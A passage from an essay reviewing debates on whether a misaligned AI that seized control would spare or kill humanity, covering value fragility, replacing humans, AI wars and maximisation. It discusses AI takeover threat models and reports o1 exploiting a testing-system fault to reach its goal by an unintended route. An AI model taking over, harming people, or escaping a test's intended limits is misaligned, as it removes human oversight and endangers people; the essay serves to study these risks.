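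This is a problem for the inequality v > c as I stated it, because c covered only the resources the AI would lose for its unrelated goals. An AI that values human-like creatures must also count what it could make from the Earth's matter. Its loss from sparing people is small only if there is nothing it would much rather turn them into. If it values present-day humanity at a millionth and an improved version at two millionths, keeping humanity as it is loses a millionth, which is a thousand times more than a billionth.

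Christiano replied that ordinary people who wanted to help some creatures would ask first, and would try something else if the creatures hated the proposed help. They would not go ahead with a change that the creatures thought was as bad as murder. Soares was more worried about creatures without very consistent preferences than about creatures that object. Such creatures could agree to every step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start, as the woodland's owner could end up with Spoilt.

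Christiano thought respecting others' preferences normally includes respecting their autonomy, so a helper wouldn't have to work out what they would want after ideal reflection. Another participant observed that anyone afraid of ruining an alien species could leave it alone. Soares moved slightly towards thinking an AI might keep humans and warp them instead of killing them, and put the chance of this at at least 1 in 1,000.

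Oliver Habryka objected for a different reason. He expected ideas such as kindness to change unpredictably as a mind reflected on them, and to lose any bias towards the status quo. He thought he might himself end up giving beings alive in 2022 no special consideration over others that could have been alive instead. Christiano did not believe that long reflection would lead people to give up 99 per cent of their kindness towards existing creatures.

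This disagreement resembles Cohen's with the maximiser. Habryka treats a preference for existing beings as something that careful thought would remove. But Nebel's version of conservatism gives a reason for the preference that doesn't rest on habit, since killing people is bad for them and never creating their replacements is bad for nobody. Nebel's distinction also helps explain the reply to Christiano from another participant, who would give up a large fraction of their resources to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future without chickens. Someone can consistently want existing chickens to do well and see no reason for there to be more of them. An AI with the same attitude to humans might treat everyone now alive decently and not care whether humanity continued after them.

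### Whether slightly wrong values are enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined a more general worry that he calls value fragility. This is the claim that if two agents have slightly different values, a future that one optimises very hard will be worth little to the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it for ever.

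Carlsmith does not take the claim as proven. It seems to depend on extreme optimisation, and he thinks it is an open question whether capable agents must optimise that hard. An AI might get 99 per cent of the value available to it from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the last 1 per cent. But he also warns against taking comfort in the idea that an AI has many values. They may not include anything you value, and even if they do, the AI may get more from pursuing the others and produce little of what you care about.

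Value fragility is also a claim about the future as a whole, whereas sparing the Earth concerns only a tiny part of it. An AI could fill the galaxy with things that people find worthless and still leave them alone on Earth. Slightly wrong values are most dangerous to people if the AI optimises the Earth too. An AI that wanted to make humans as happy as possible, but had a slightly mistaken idea of happiness, might do dreadful things to them. One that only wanted to leave them undisturbed would have fewer ways to go wrong, because it wouldn't be searching for the most extreme way to improve them. It would still need to decide what counts as disturbing them, such as whether deflecting an asteroid does.

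### If the replacement really would be better

So far the AI's values have been strange or mistaken. In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Seth Baum and Andrea Owe (2022) ask what should happen if its values are neither. They imagine a genie that can rearrange the reachable universe but must take its moral views from humans. Their "Difficult Question" is whether humans should be replaced by something superior in every morally relevant respect if that meant all humans would die.

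A maximiser has to accept replacement if it would produce the highest total. Cohen's conservative might refuse, but only if the new beings were not too much better, and Baum and Owe put no limit on how much better they could be. On Baum and Owe's view, one also can't refuse just because the victims would be human, since they find it "absolutely compelling" that nobody should favour a species merely because it is that species. They ask the same question about replacing all life on Earth.

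Baum and Owe propose to preserve the Earth and its surroundings and to optimise everything else. The universe has an estimated 10¹¹ to 10¹² galaxies, so even if only a small part of it is reachable, an agent could set aside the whole Milky Way and still have almost all of the reachable universe to optimise. They think the case for this compromise is strong, though they cannot definitively reject the argument for replacing everything.

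A strict maximiser would not spare the Earth just because the sacrifice is small, any more than Arnault would give money away just because he is rich. But Baum and Owe also say that preservation may have value in itself, and that this value could be greater than the gain from optimising the Earth but less than the gain from optimising other planets. The Earth would also serve as insurance, because if the AI misunderstood its instructions and filled the rest of the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, one place would still have something good in it.

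The value of this insurance depends on the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose optimising the Earth would make it 1,000 times better, but the project might fail and leave everything it touched worthless. An agent that maximises expected total value should preserve the Earth only if the chance of failure is above 99.9 per cent. Now suppose the agent has diminishing returns and values the universe at the square root of its total value. If success would make the rest of the cosmos worth a trillion times as much as the present Earth, this agent should preserve the Earth if the chance of failure is above about 1 in 2,000, even if it puts no special value on what already exists.

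The AI that carried out the project might face the Difficult Question itself. Baum and Owe suggest that it could discover better methods as it spread outwards, making the regions it optimised first look inferior. It would then have to decide whether to replace its earlier work, and perhaps itself. They suggest that it could preserve those regions too and use the new methods further out.

### Haste and war

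An AI with the right sort of value might still sacrifice the Earth if it were in a hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to prefer fast plans, because a plan that takes a week has fewer chances to go wrong than one that takes a century. It might also act early to stop people from building a rival, since it doesn't control when they might build one.

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Developing a few days sooner would gain society as a whole almost nothing in the long run, but it could give one side in a war a much larger share. Suppose two equally matched AIs are fighting over everything, and one of them would lower its chance of winning from 50 to 49 per cent by keeping the Earth liveable. By sparing the Earth, it would give up an expected hundredth of everything, ten million times a billionth. An AI that valued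 the Earth at a thousandth of everything would spare it in peacetime but destroy it in this war. If both sides valued the Earth and could make a binding agreement to spare it, neither side's chance of winning would fall, and each would again give up only a tiny share.

Weak AIs may be more dangerous to people than strong ones for a similar reason. Christiano suggests that a weak AI might carry out threats to make humans back down, as the woodland's owner might burn the wood to deter a baron, or might be unable to protect itself without killing them. A very powerful AI could spare humanity using less than a trillionth of its resources, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from people. Another participant thought that several superintelligent guards for every person would need few resources compared with keeping the person alive. If so, the possibility that people would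 build a rival, which worries Soares, gives a powerful AI that values people slightly a reason to guard them, but not to kill them.

Soares doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That would remove much of the pressure that Christiano fears. People would be safer as a result if the winning AI cared about them, but Soares expects that it would not.

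Option value gives an AI a reason not to rush to destroy the Earth. Suppose an indifferent AI thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will discover, in time to act, that the Earth is worth a thousandth of everything. Keeping that option open is worth about a billionth of everything, which is the top of Christiano's range for what an AI would lose by sparing people. But if the AI is in a race with a hundredth of everything at stake, a billionth is far too little to matter.

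The participants' overall estimates are guesses. Christiano gives about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths. Another participant first gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover by a misaligned AI would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered it to about 20 per cent.

### Whether an AI would be a maximiser

All these calculations assume that the AI compares totals. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real intelligence doesn't work like this. Living things have many values that evolved at different times, respond to different situations and often conflict. He thinks the conflict is useful, because when one value favours an extreme course, others counteract it. He also thinks that language models have absorbed a similar mixture from human writing, and that one asked to design a system for making as many paperclips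 as possible would not propose using human flesh, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

Heylighen also argues that no agent could maximise a single goal in the real world. A chess player comparing every possible game would face about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. The world outside chess has no fixed list of moves. An AI that set out to remove every obstacle to paperclip production would have to consider an endless list of them, including termites, sunspots and nesting birds. He concludes that the pursuit of broad instrumental goals such as power could not lead an AI to exterminate humanity.

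This second argument is too weak, because an agent can do great damage without finding the best possible plan. It can ignore termites while removing the obstacles that matter most. Yudkowsky uses the chess program Stockfish to make a different point, that a strong player will fight for every pawn without any human passion for winning. But Stockfish is also a good counterexample to Heylighen's argument, because it beats people without comparing every possible game.

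AI systems also sometimes take unconventional steps. In one security test that Yudkowsky describes, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to capture a secret text by breaking into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a fault in the testing system, used it to start the program, and made the program output the text. Nobody was harmed, but the testers hadn't intended the model to reach its goal this way.

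Heylighen's claim about conflicting values is more promising, but values restrain each other only if some of them favour restraint. Ten million strange goals could limit one another without any of them protecting people. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI had a hundred assorted goals, it would want the Sun's entire output if even one of them could always be advanced a little further with more energy. The other ninety-nine would save the Earth only if at least one of them gave the AI a reason to let sunlight reach it.

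If Heylighen is right that language models learn human values along with human knowledge, they might learn something close to what Christiano meant by kindness, since people often write about wanting others to live as they choose. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that behaving well in familiar situations is weak evidence of how an AI would act once it could reshape the world. Even an AI that learned human values perfectly might not spare the Earth, since people with those values have cleared old forests when they wanted the land for something else.
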